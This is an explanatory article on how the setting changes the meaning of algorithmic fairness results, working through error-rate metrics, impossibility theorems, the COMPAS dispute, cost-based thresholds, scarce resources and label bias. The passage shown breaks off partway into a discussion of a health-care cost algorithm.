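# How the setting changes what an algorithmic fairness result means

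## What does a fairness result measure, and what does it leave open?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how systems that make predictions about people treat different groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. Banks use such systems to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. The field took its current form around 2016, but its central puzzle is older. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair test, then showed that they could not all hold at once.

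A fairness result is a measurement, theorem or tested correction that compares how a system treats different groups. The same result can support different conclusions in different settings, largely because the numbers include so little information about the setting. A setting here means the decision that a prediction informs, the people it affects, and the institution and its rules.

### From a score to four counts

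Most of these systems share a simple structure, which Baumann (2025) describes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. A model uses what an institution knows about a person to predict an outcome that nobody can observe yet, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The model learns from past cases in which the outcome is on record. That recorded outcome, such as rearrest within two years or default on a loan, is called the label. The model usually outputs a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of the outcome, and the institution flags or selects people whose score is above a threshold. A flag could lead to detention, a refused loan or a place in a care programme.

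Once outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four cells. A true positive was flagged and has the outcome, while a false positive was flagged but doesn't have it. A false negative has the outcome but wasn't flagged, and a true negative has neither the outcome nor a flag. "Positive" doesn't mean good or bad. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call the choice of positive outcome arbitrary. A lender could use either default or repayment. Swapping the two turns every false positive into a false negative, which causes much confusion when people compare results across fields.

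Suppose an institution uses one tool on two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people have the outcome, and the tool flags 600 people, 360 of them correctly. In group B, 300 people have the outcome, and the tool flags 300 people, 180 of them correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (outcome, flagged) | 360 | 180 |
| False positives (no outcome, flagged) | 240 | 120 |
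| False negatives (outcome, not flagged) | 140 | 120 |
| True negatives (no outcome, not flagged) | 260 | 580 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, which is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The calculations that follow don't depend on what the outcome is or what happens to a person who is flagged, so both can stay unspecified for now.

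### The main criteria

A group fairness criterion usually requires a rate from this table to be equal across groups. The criteria differ mainly in which people the rate's denominator includes.

| Criterion | Rate that must match | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 60% | 30% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 48% | 17% |
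| Equalized odds | False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 28% | 40% |
| Predictive parity | Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged, which was 240 of 500 (48%) in group A and 120 of 700 (17%) in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool missed, and it was higher in group B, at 120 of 300 (40%) compared with 140 of 500 (28%) in group A. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and it was 60% in both groups (360 of 600 and 180 of 300). The tool therefore satisfies predictive parity but fails demographic parity and both conditions of equalized odds.

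Unlike the other fairness criteria, demographic parity ignores the label. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give several possible reasons for wanting this, including a belief that the label is badly measured or that everyone would prefer the same decision regardless of their outcome. Its appeal varies with the setting. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions but leaves it out of an analysis of reoffending, where it is hard to justify.

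Calibration applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated within groups if, for every score *s* and every group,

P(outcome, given score *s* and the group) = *s*.

If a score is calibrated, 70% of the people in either group with a score of 0.7 should have the outcome. Calibration resembles predictive parity, but Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold. Suppose the tool flags 100 people in each group, with calibrated scores of either 0.7 or 0.5. If 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second have the higher score, precision is 66% in the first group and 54% in the second. Precision differs because the groups have different mixes of scores, even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

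Calibration also tends to arrive without anyone aiming for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, show that ordinary training often produces it to a close approximation, provided the model can infer group membership from its inputs. A developer who reports calibration within groups may therefore be reporting ordinary good modelling, with no special effort at fairness behind it. (The same chapter uses the names independence, separation and sufficiency for, roughly, demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, and much of the theoretical literature follows it.)

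### Measurements, theorems and corrections

The rates in the table above were measured for one tool, at one threshold, on one population, against one label, and changing any of these can change the rates. A theorem holds for any numbers that meet its assumptions, whether they come from a bank or a court, but applying it to a particular tool requires that tool's numbers.

A tested correction is a change to a system that someone has shown to narrow a gap. Developers can alter the training data, alter the training process, or adjust the trained model's outputs, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one correction of the last type on eight evaluations, from criminal justice and agricultural lending to student grades. The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 pairs of model and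 dataset where the share flagged initially differed between groups by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 pairs where the gap began below 5 points. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on data held back from training.

There are only eight evaluations, including four near-equal cases, and two of the eight use the same law school data. Still, the results show that the claim "this method reduces unfairness" is incomplete unless it states how large the gap was before the method was applied, which fairness criterion was used, and how the thresholds were fitted.

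### Why the criteria conflict

In most real cases, even a better tool could not satisfy every criterion at once, and simple counting shows why. In group A, the tool correctly flags 72% of the 500 people with the outcome, or 360 people. At a precision of 60%, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones, so the 360 true positives come with 360 × 40/60 = 240 false positives. Dividing 240 by the 500 people without the outcome gives a false positive rate of 48%.

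With *p* for the base rate, PPV for precision (short for positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, the same steps yield the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.72 = 0.48
- Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.60 = 0.17

Under predictive parity, the middle factor is the same for both groups, but the first factor is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B because their base rates differ. The two error rates therefore cannot both be equal across the groups.

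The institution still has some choice over where the gap appears. It could lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 17% and keep precision at 60%, but the tool would then have to miss about 74% of the people in group A who have the outcome, compared with 40% in group B. It could instead give group B the same error rates as group A. The tool would then flag 552 people in group B, only 216 of them correctly, and precision there would fall to 39%.

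Berk and colleagues illustrate the same conflict by starting with equal error rates. In their invented table of women on parole, half fail, and the false positive and false negative rates are both 40%. For men, they double the number who fail and keep the error rates the same. That change alone lowers the share of "will fail" predictions that are wrong from 40% to 25%, and raises the share of "will succeed" predictions that are wrong from 40% to 57%. When they retune the tool for men to bring the second share back to 40%, the men's false negative rate drops to 20%, half the women's.

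The identity allows an exception for a tool that never produces a false positive. Such a tool has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and it can also miss the same share of people in each. Few real tools come close to having no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

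- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, an institution can meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score doesn't distinguish one person from another.

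The core of the proof fits the running example. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome: 500 in group A, 300 in group B. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. The other two conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so

- Group A: 500*x* + 500*y* = 500
- Group B: 700*x* + 300*y* = 300

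The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Everyone without the outcome scores zero and everyone with it scores one, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results don't depend on how the scores are produced, so they also apply to a human judge who estimates probabilities.

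Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates and with calibration when base rates differ. Suppose the outcome occurs in 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and a tool with equal error rates flags a share *T* of people with the outcome and a share *F* of those without it. The tool flags 0.5*T* + 0.5*F* of group A and 0.3*T* + 0.7*F* of group B. These shares are equal only when *T* = *F*, meaning the tool flags people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that, with unequal base rates, meeting both criteria amounts to random selection. Calibration conflicts with demographic parity because a calibrated score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores.

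All of these theorems establish that some gap must exist, but they don't establish that the gap we observe had to be as large as it is. An equation in Matsui Smola and Smola helps to separate these two claims. In the running table, the tool flags 60% of group A and 30% of group B. If the tool made errors in group A at group B's rates, it would flag about 39% of group A. So roughly 9 points of the 30-point gap come from the difference in base rates, and the other 21 come from the tool's different error rates in the two groups. The theorems on their own do not settle whether anyone could or should remove those 21 points.

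The main theorem in Matsui Smola and Smola concerns a different issue, and it holds even when base rates are equal. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity between the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, any finite list of such comparisons can come out equal while a further one does not, so passing a checklist never certifies that a system is fair. The proof is sound, but it relies on a very broad notion of unfairness, under which any difference between the groups' data counts. The criterion a system violates may therefore be one nobody has a reason to care about. In practice, we think it is right to read the result more modestly and treat a passed checklist as evidence about the items on it.

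### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems became well known because of an argument about a real tool. COMPAS is a risk score that some US courts use, sold by a company then named Northpointe and now Equivant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the label was a new arrest within two years. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag. Its published counts give these rates for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

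| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the middle rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, and the journalists concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe cited the bottom row in reply, arguing that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to be rearrested. Other critics of the ProPublica analysis added that the score was calibrated.

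Both sides computed their figures correctly from the same counts. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, as they do here (51% and 39%), a tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. The small difference in precision does not explain the gap in false positive rates. If we set precision to 61% for both groups in the identity and keep the false negative rates unchanged, the false positive rates are 49% and 22%, slightly further apart than the real ones.

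Equalized odds is still violated when the cutoff for "high risk" is raised from a score of 5, which some critics considered too low, to 8. ProPublica reran its analysis with the higher cutoff and found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at that cutoff.

The remaining disagreement was about which rate expresses fairness. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that error rates fit the viewpoint of the people being assessed. A defendant who will not be arrested again wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged, and in Broward County that chance depended heavily on race. Precision fits the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who sees the flag before knowing the outcome. We find both concerns reasonable, and further analysis of the same counts could not rank them. Kleinberg and colleagues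 explicitly decline to recommend how to handle such conflicts, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

Another common measure, the selection ratio, divides one group's rate of receiving the favourable decision by another group's. The running table does not contain enough information to calculate it, because it does not specify whether being flagged is favourable. If a flag brings a benefit, 30% of group B and 60% of group A receive the favourable decision, so the ratio is 0.5 and group B is worse off. If a flag brings a burden, the favourable decision is not being flagged. With the same counts, 40% of group A and 70% of group B then receive it, so the ratio is 0.57 and group A is worse off. Narla had to deal with this in practice, since a low ratio signalled harm where the model predicted passing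 the bar exam, but a high ratio signalled harm where it predicted loan default.

Every rate in the table except the share flagged depends on the label. The 500 and the 300 are counts of people whose records show the outcome, and records can be wrong more often for one group than for another, as can happen when arrests are used to measure crime. Even then, the formulas give exact-looking percentages, and the theorems still hold for the recorded outcome.

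The counts also don't show how a gap came about. Barocas and colleagues note that a difference in acceptance rates could come from a decision-maker who spitefully takes group membership into account, or from an inequality in society that gives one group an advantage before anyone applies. These causes can produce identical tables, but they call for different remedies from different people.

The choice of remedy also depends on options that the calculation leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues observe that fairness criteria compare how a system distributes the available decisions but do not test whether those decisions are acceptable. A court that chooses only between release, bail and detention could equalize whichever rate it liked, but it might help defendants more by texting them reminders of court dates, or by paying for transport and childcare so that they can attend.

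## Who gains or loses from a prediction and from its mistakes?

The running table doesn't show what the outcome was or what happened to a flagged person. Which group is worse off depends on both. Suppose four institutions each use a tool that produces the counts in the table.

| Institution | Predicted outcome | Effect of a flag | Mistake that hurts the person | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
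| Court | Rearrest | Detention | Detaining someone who would not be rearrested | 48% | 17% |
| Bank | Default | Refused loan | Refusing someone who would repay | 48% | 17% |
| Hospital | Serious illness | Extra care | Missing someone who will fall ill | 28% | 40% |
| Employer | Good performance | Interview | Passing over someone who would do well | 28% | 40% |

Group A is worse off at the court and the bank, because the tool burdens a larger share of that group's harmless members. Group B is worse off at the hospital and the employer, because the tool misses a larger share of the people in that group it should select.

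The other mistake in each setting leads to the same conclusion. A miss by the court's tool benefits the person who should have been flagged, and group B gets more of these misses. A wrong flag at the hospital gives a patient help they don't need, and group A gets more of these flags. The tool flags members of group A more often whether or not they have the outcome, which is bad for them in a court and good for them in a hospital.

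### Punitive and assistive uses

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a toolkit for auditing models and distinguishes punitive uses, where a flag brings a burden such as a fine, from assistive uses, where it brings a benefit such as help with housing. It advises auditors to compare false positives across groups when the use is punitive and false negatives when it is assistive. Its appendix explains that extra help does not hurt a person who didn't need it, but missing a person who did need it could. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the same rule to language models that classify people, and some decision trees for choosing a metric also branch on whether the use is punitive or assistive.

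The rule narrows the choice of metric but doesn't settle it, because an auditor can divide each kind of mistake by two different totals. For assistive uses, Saleiro and colleagues list both the false negative rate and the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. At the hospital, 140 of the 400 unflagged people in group A will fall ill (35%), compared with 120 of 700 in group B (17%). Group A is worse off by this measure, but group B is worse off by the false negative rate. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides likewise counted false positives but divided them by different totals.

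*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) takes a different view of punitive uses. It puts precision first, on the ground that criminal justice presumes innocence, and asks for a sufficiently high level in each group rather than a match between groups. The court in the example would probably fail that test for everyone, since 40% of the people it detains in either group would not have been rearrested. This is a fair criticism of any audit that only compares groups. (*Fairness in machine learning*, a 2020 paper, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness.)

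Many uses are punitive for one person and assistive for another. Saleiro and colleagues class housing inspections as punitive because violations lead to fines and repair costs. Two of the same researchers later classed inspections in San Jose, California, as assistive because they protect tenants (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*). Both descriptions are accurate, so an auditor has to decide whether to compare landlords or tenants across neighbourhoods.

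Child welfare is harder because the burden and the benefit can fall on the same family. When someone reports suspected abuse, a call screener decides whether the agency will look into it. *Sibyl* (2021), a study with screeners in Colorado, reports that a missed case can prolong a child's suffering or end in death, while a needless investigation can distress the whole family and damage the parents' work and social standing. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) adds the burden of over-surveillance. An audit that looked at only one kind of mistake would therefore miss harms to either the children or the parents. Responses to a report also vary. The field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025) tracked outcomes ranging from high-risk investigations to voluntary resources for families the agency chose not to investigate.

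A loan can ruin the borrower. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) draws on simulations of borrowers' later finances to argue that the worst mistake for applicants is a loan they cannot repay. It calls this mistake a false positive because it treats approval as the positive decision. In the running table a flag predicts default, so the same mistake is a false negative. It happens to 40% of eventual defaulters in group B and 28% in group A. On this view group B is worse off, which reverses the conclusion from the bank's row even though the bank's decisions are the same.

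Help can also harm people who don't need it. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied a system for spotting students at risk of dropping out, using 168,550 records from a college in Ontario, Canada. They describe an adviser with a list of forty flagged students. One is managing well and takes the flag as a sign that she doesn't belong. A struggling international student isn't on the list because the model scored them as likely to succeed. The scene is a composite based on fieldwork, so it doesn't show how common such stigma is, but it is a reason not to assume that unneeded help is harmless. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) sensibly suggests that the harm of unneeded support in the justice system depends on how welcome and how restrictive that support is.

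### Setting a threshold from the costs

If an institution can put a cost on each mistake, it can work out where its threshold should be. Suppose a calibrated score gives a person a probability *p* of having the outcome. Flagging that person is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and the mistake costs C(FP). Not flagging them is a mistake with probability *p*, and that mistake costs C(FN). Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

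(1 − *p*) × C(FP) < *p* × C(FN),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

If a court considers detaining a harmless person three times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested, it should detain only people whose probability of rearrest is above 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A hospital deciding whom to telephone might assign a harm of 1 to a needless call and 9 to a missed patient, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. For a person with a 40% chance of the outcome, detention has an expected harm of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and release has an expected harm of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the court should release them. At the same 40% chance, calling has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and not calling has an expected harm of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so the hospital should call.

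By the same formula, a threshold of *t* makes sense only if a false positive is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a false negative. A court that detains everyone whose predicted risk is above 0.5 is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, even if nobody there has said so. Error rates also change with the threshold, so an audit of the hospital's tool at 0.10 would be a poor guide to the same model at 0.75.

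The hard part is deciding whose losses to count. Suppose a bank loses 9 on a default and forgoes 1 when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 0.10. The applicant might lose 2 from a needless refusal and 3 from a default, which puts the threshold at 0.40. An applicant with a 25% chance of default would then be better off with the loan, while the bank would be better off refusing it. Both calculations are correct, but they count different losses. A regulator could also count losses to other people, such as the effect of defaults on a neighbourhood.

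Harm to the public and harm to individuals can also be greatest in different groups. The hospital's tool misses 140 sick people in group A and 120 in group B. A health department that counts untreated illness would see the larger problem in group A, even though a sick person in group A is more likely to get care than one in group B.

The people who decide how much weight each kind of mistake gets often don't bear its consequences. McConvey and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a vendor chooses what to predict and optimise, the college answers for the results, and students live with mistakes they can't see or contest. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* separates the question of who should set the trade-off between the two kinds of mistake from the question of whether they are equally serious. Keeping these questions separate seems right, since a formula that takes the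 weights as inputs doesn't determine who should choose them. The formula also gives every mistake of the same kind the same weight, although a week in jail does more harm to an hourly worker with children than to someone with savings.

### When places are limited

The threshold formula assumes that an institution can act on everyone above the line. Many programmes can't. They have staff for 150 cases or 500 visits, so they rank people by risk and work down the list until the places run out. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that the costs of the two mistakes then have no effect on who should get a place. If there are *k* places and *N* people with the outcome, then

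- false positives = *k* − true positives
- false negatives = *N* − true positives

When the number of places is fixed, each additional true positive removes one false positive and one false negative, so the best list is the one with the most true positives, however harmful each kind of mistake is. The harm from each kind still matters when someone decides how many places to fund.

Scarcity also changes which fairness measure is useful. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes work with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which wanted to prepare social service plans for people likely to return on minor charges but could prepare only about 150. The model ranked 415,614 people by their chance of a new case or jail booking within six months. In the first half of 2017, 18,374 of them (4.4%) returned, including 109 of the top 150 (73%).

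A wrong flag did these people little harm, because the office would use a plan only if the person came back. People who returned and had no plan lost out. That makes the false negative rate relevant, but even a perfect list of 150 would have missed more than 99% of the 18,374. The researchers therefore compared recall, which is one minus the false negative rate, or the share of people with the outcome whom the programme reaches. Recall was 0.81% in the best-served group and 0.66% among white people, so the best-served group had a 23% better chance of being reached, even though the corresponding false negative rates of 99.19% and 99.34% look almost identical.

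The uncorrected list gave Hispanic people too few places relative to their share of those who returned. The researchers corrected this by giving each racial or ethnic group its own cutoff, which lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or three fewer correct selections out of 150. Keeping all of the original 150 and adding people until recall was equal would have required 218 places. The researchers also offered the office a version in which recall rose with each group's rate of return, so that the programme might narrow existing gaps over time. Equal recall gave Black people fewer places than the uncorrected list did, while the second version kept their number closer to the original.

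*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) then tested the method on four more problems. Three came from work with governments, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects.

| Problem | Predicted outcome | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
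|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students over-age for their grade and others |
| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

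They chose the group cutoffs on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as a real programme would have to. Without a correction, the models had large recall gaps in every setting, ranging from 50% higher recall for white people in Johnson County to a gap of as much as 250% in El Salvador. Using separate cutoffs greatly reduced the gaps and changed average precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

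The researchers suggest that little accuracy was lost because places were scarce. When places are few, many people just below the cutoff have nearly the same risk as those just above it, so swapping some of them reduces accuracy only slightly. The researchers expect a larger loss where places are plentiful or where the model predicts one group much less well.

Bachmat and Livni Navon show how much equalising recall, the share of people in need who receive a place, can reduce the total number reached. Suppose two groups of 1,000 each contain 100 people in need, and there are 100 places. The model identifies everyone in need in the first group but can't distinguish between people in the second, where each has a 10% chance of being in need. Giving every place to the first group reaches 100 people in need. Equal recall would send about 91 places to the second group and reach only about 18 people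 in need, nine in each group. They propose a milder rule that equalises the number reached in each group as a share of the number the programme could reach by giving that group every place. That maximum is 100 people in the first group and 10 in the second, so the rule splits the places evenly and reaches 55 people in need.

The example is much more extreme than any of the four problems. But all four came from one research team and one kind of programme, so we should expect the loss to be small only where the model ranks both groups reasonably well.

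Scarcity also affects which corrections work. Lamba and colleagues compared several corrections on the same four problems, and only those that used separate cutoffs removed the gaps consistently. Deleting race from the Johnson County data made the gap slightly worse on average. Training a model to have equal false negative rates did little, because the training method equalised the rates at its default threshold, while the programmes used a much higher cutoff to fill a fixed number of places. At that cutoff, the rates were no longer guaranteed to be equal.

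Comparing recall makes most sense when the people who have the predicted outcome are also the people the programme can help. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Johnson County. The model was good at finding people who would return to jail. In a check on past data, 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest did return. But their needs might have been too severe for outreach to help, so each month the researchers split 100 outreach places among people at high, medium and low risk, and compared them with similar people randomly assigned to receive only the usual services. Outreach had its greatest effect in the high-risk group, which supports comparing recall near the top of the list. If it had worked best at medium risk, the fairness finding would have needed re-examining, because the model predicted less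 well for Black people in the middle and lower parts of the ranking.

Housing programmes have used the same kind of ranking to allocate money. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) ranks people facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by their risk of homelessness. The model outperformed simpler ways of setting priorities by at least 20%, and the paper reports that it was fair across race and gender.

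### Early screens and final decisions

The harm a mistake does also depends on what happens next. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares an automated résumé screen with a tool used in criminal justice. If the screen wrongly rejects an applicant, the application is over, but if it wrongly passes one, the employer does a little extra work and can still reject the applicant after the interview. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

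The employer in the running example shows how much a second stage can change. Suppose its interviewers accept 90% of the suitable applicants they meet and 20% of the unsuitable ones, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable applicants who pass the screen | 48% | 17% | 31 points |
| Unsuitable applicants who get the job | 10% | 3% | 6 points |
| Suitable applicants whom the screen rejects | 28% | 40% | 12 points |
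| Suitable applicants who don't get the job | 35% | 46% | 11 points |

The interview removes most of the gap in false positives but barely changes the gap in false negatives, because interviewers never meet the people the screen rejected. An auditor who looked only at the screen would see the false positive gap as the larger problem, even though most of it disappears before anyone is hired.

This reasoning depends on the later check doing little harm to the person who goes through it. An interview usually does little harm, but when a child-welfare agency wrongly selects a family, the later check is the investigation, which itself harms the family.

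## Does the recorded outcome measure what matters in each setting?

If a label is wrong more often for one group than for another, an unfair model can pass a fairness check. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police record the offences of 80% of the reoffenders in group A and only 50% of those in group B. The recorded reoffending rates are then 24% and 15%. A model calibrated to these records gives group A an average risk of 24% and group B an average risk of 15%. It passes a calibration check, although the true risk is 30% in both groups.

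Records like these can also make an even-handed tool look unfair. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and a tool flags 60% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who don't, in both groups. An auditor who has only the police records would measure these rates:

| | True rate, both groups | Measured, group A | Measured, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
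| Precision | 56% | 45% | 28% |

In group B, the tool flags 180 people who reoffend, but 90 of them have no recorded reoffence and so count as false positives. The auditor might conclude that the tool is too harsh on group B and raise the threshold for that group, which would make the tool unfair to group A. The measured false negative rate is accurate only because police in this example are equally likely to record offences by flagged and unflagged people.

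The same numbers could describe a hospital where 30% of each group is ill, but doctors diagnose 80% of cases in group A and 50% in group B. A model trained on diagnoses would again score group A higher, but here the error would hurt group B because its members would get less care.

### Rearrest and crime

Courts want to predict crime, but their records mostly contain arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite two studies in which enforcement did not match offending. In Seattle, Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people who did, because police were concentrated in certain areas. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods with similar amounts of speeding. Arrest data can become an even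 less accurate measure of crime if police send patrols wherever past arrests were high.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information can make a model worse when it is trained on a proxy label, though developers usually assume it will help or, at worst, make no difference. For example, suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person probably committed fewer offences for the same record and is less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on rearrests that uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore raise that person's score when it should lower it.

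Their theorem gives the effect of adding a feature on the model's average squared error in predicting the true outcome:

change in error = *V* − 2*C*

Among people who are alike on the model's other features, *V* is the average variance in the new predictions, and *C* is the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. If the label is the true outcome, *C* equals *V*, so the error changes by −*V* and cannot rise. With a proxy label, *C* can be less than half of *V*, or even negative, and the error then rises.

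The researchers applied this to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and a second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Because nobody had recorded true offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, while the model with location did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest data can't show which assumption is right, so a court can't decide whether to include location by checking which model predicts rearrest better.

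Some auditors use a fairness measure that doesn't depend on the label. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data that auditors need, compares error rates in its public health case but uses demographic parity in its recidivism case because of the history of racial bias in rearrests. That choice is understandable, but demographic parity can't show whether a gap between groups comes from policing or behaviour.

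The damage from a biased label also varies between datasets. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that added increasing amounts of label bias to several datasets. Gaps in error rates grew most where the other inputs strongly predicted group membership, since a model that can't tell the groups apart can't easily score them differently. In the COMPAS data, even the maximum added bias made no significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring about COMPAS, because the experiment tested the effect of adding errors to the recorded arrests and could not show whether the records already contained errors.

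### Default, job performance and past hiring

Loan repayment is less open to dispute as a label than arrest is. A lender's accounts show whether a borrower paid, and that record doesn't depend on where police patrol or what a manager thinks of the borrower. A calibration check against repayment therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the same check against rearrest.

Some labels are more accurate than others, but even an accurate label can record an injustice. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, where data misrepresent the world as it is, from societal bias, where data accurately record an unjust state of affairs. Repayment records can have little statistical bias and still have a lot of societal bias. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a person whom employers refuse to hire because of a disability, and who then struggles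 to repay a loan. If the person defaults, the record is accurate and the lender loses money. A lender that approves equal shares of the disabled and non-disabled people who would repay can still leave that person without a loan, because the comparison excludes people who would default.

Default on a particular loan is also narrower than creditworthiness. A borrower who defaults on a short, expensive loan might have repaid a longer, cheaper one. The inputs can also be less reliable than the label. Mitchell and colleagues note that credit histories often count only loans from formal institutions, so they understate the record of immigrant communities that have relied more on informal lending.

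Employers rarely have a label as clear as repayment. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, note that hiring tools predict past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, and that racial and gender bias affects both. If managers give a good rating to 80% of the strong workers in one group and 50% of those in another, the opening example applies unchanged. Past hiring decisions are even harder to interpret. If they are the label, a false negative is a person whom recruiters hired but the tool would reject. Equal false negative rates would show only that the tool would reject the same share of the people hired from each group. That could be true even if recruiters had turned away excellent candidates from one group for years.

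### Cost and medical need

Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring only in passing. Their study, probably the best-known case of a misleading label, concerns programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Hospitals and insurers choose the patients using commercial tools, which industry estimates suggest score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained medical records, insurance claims and one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

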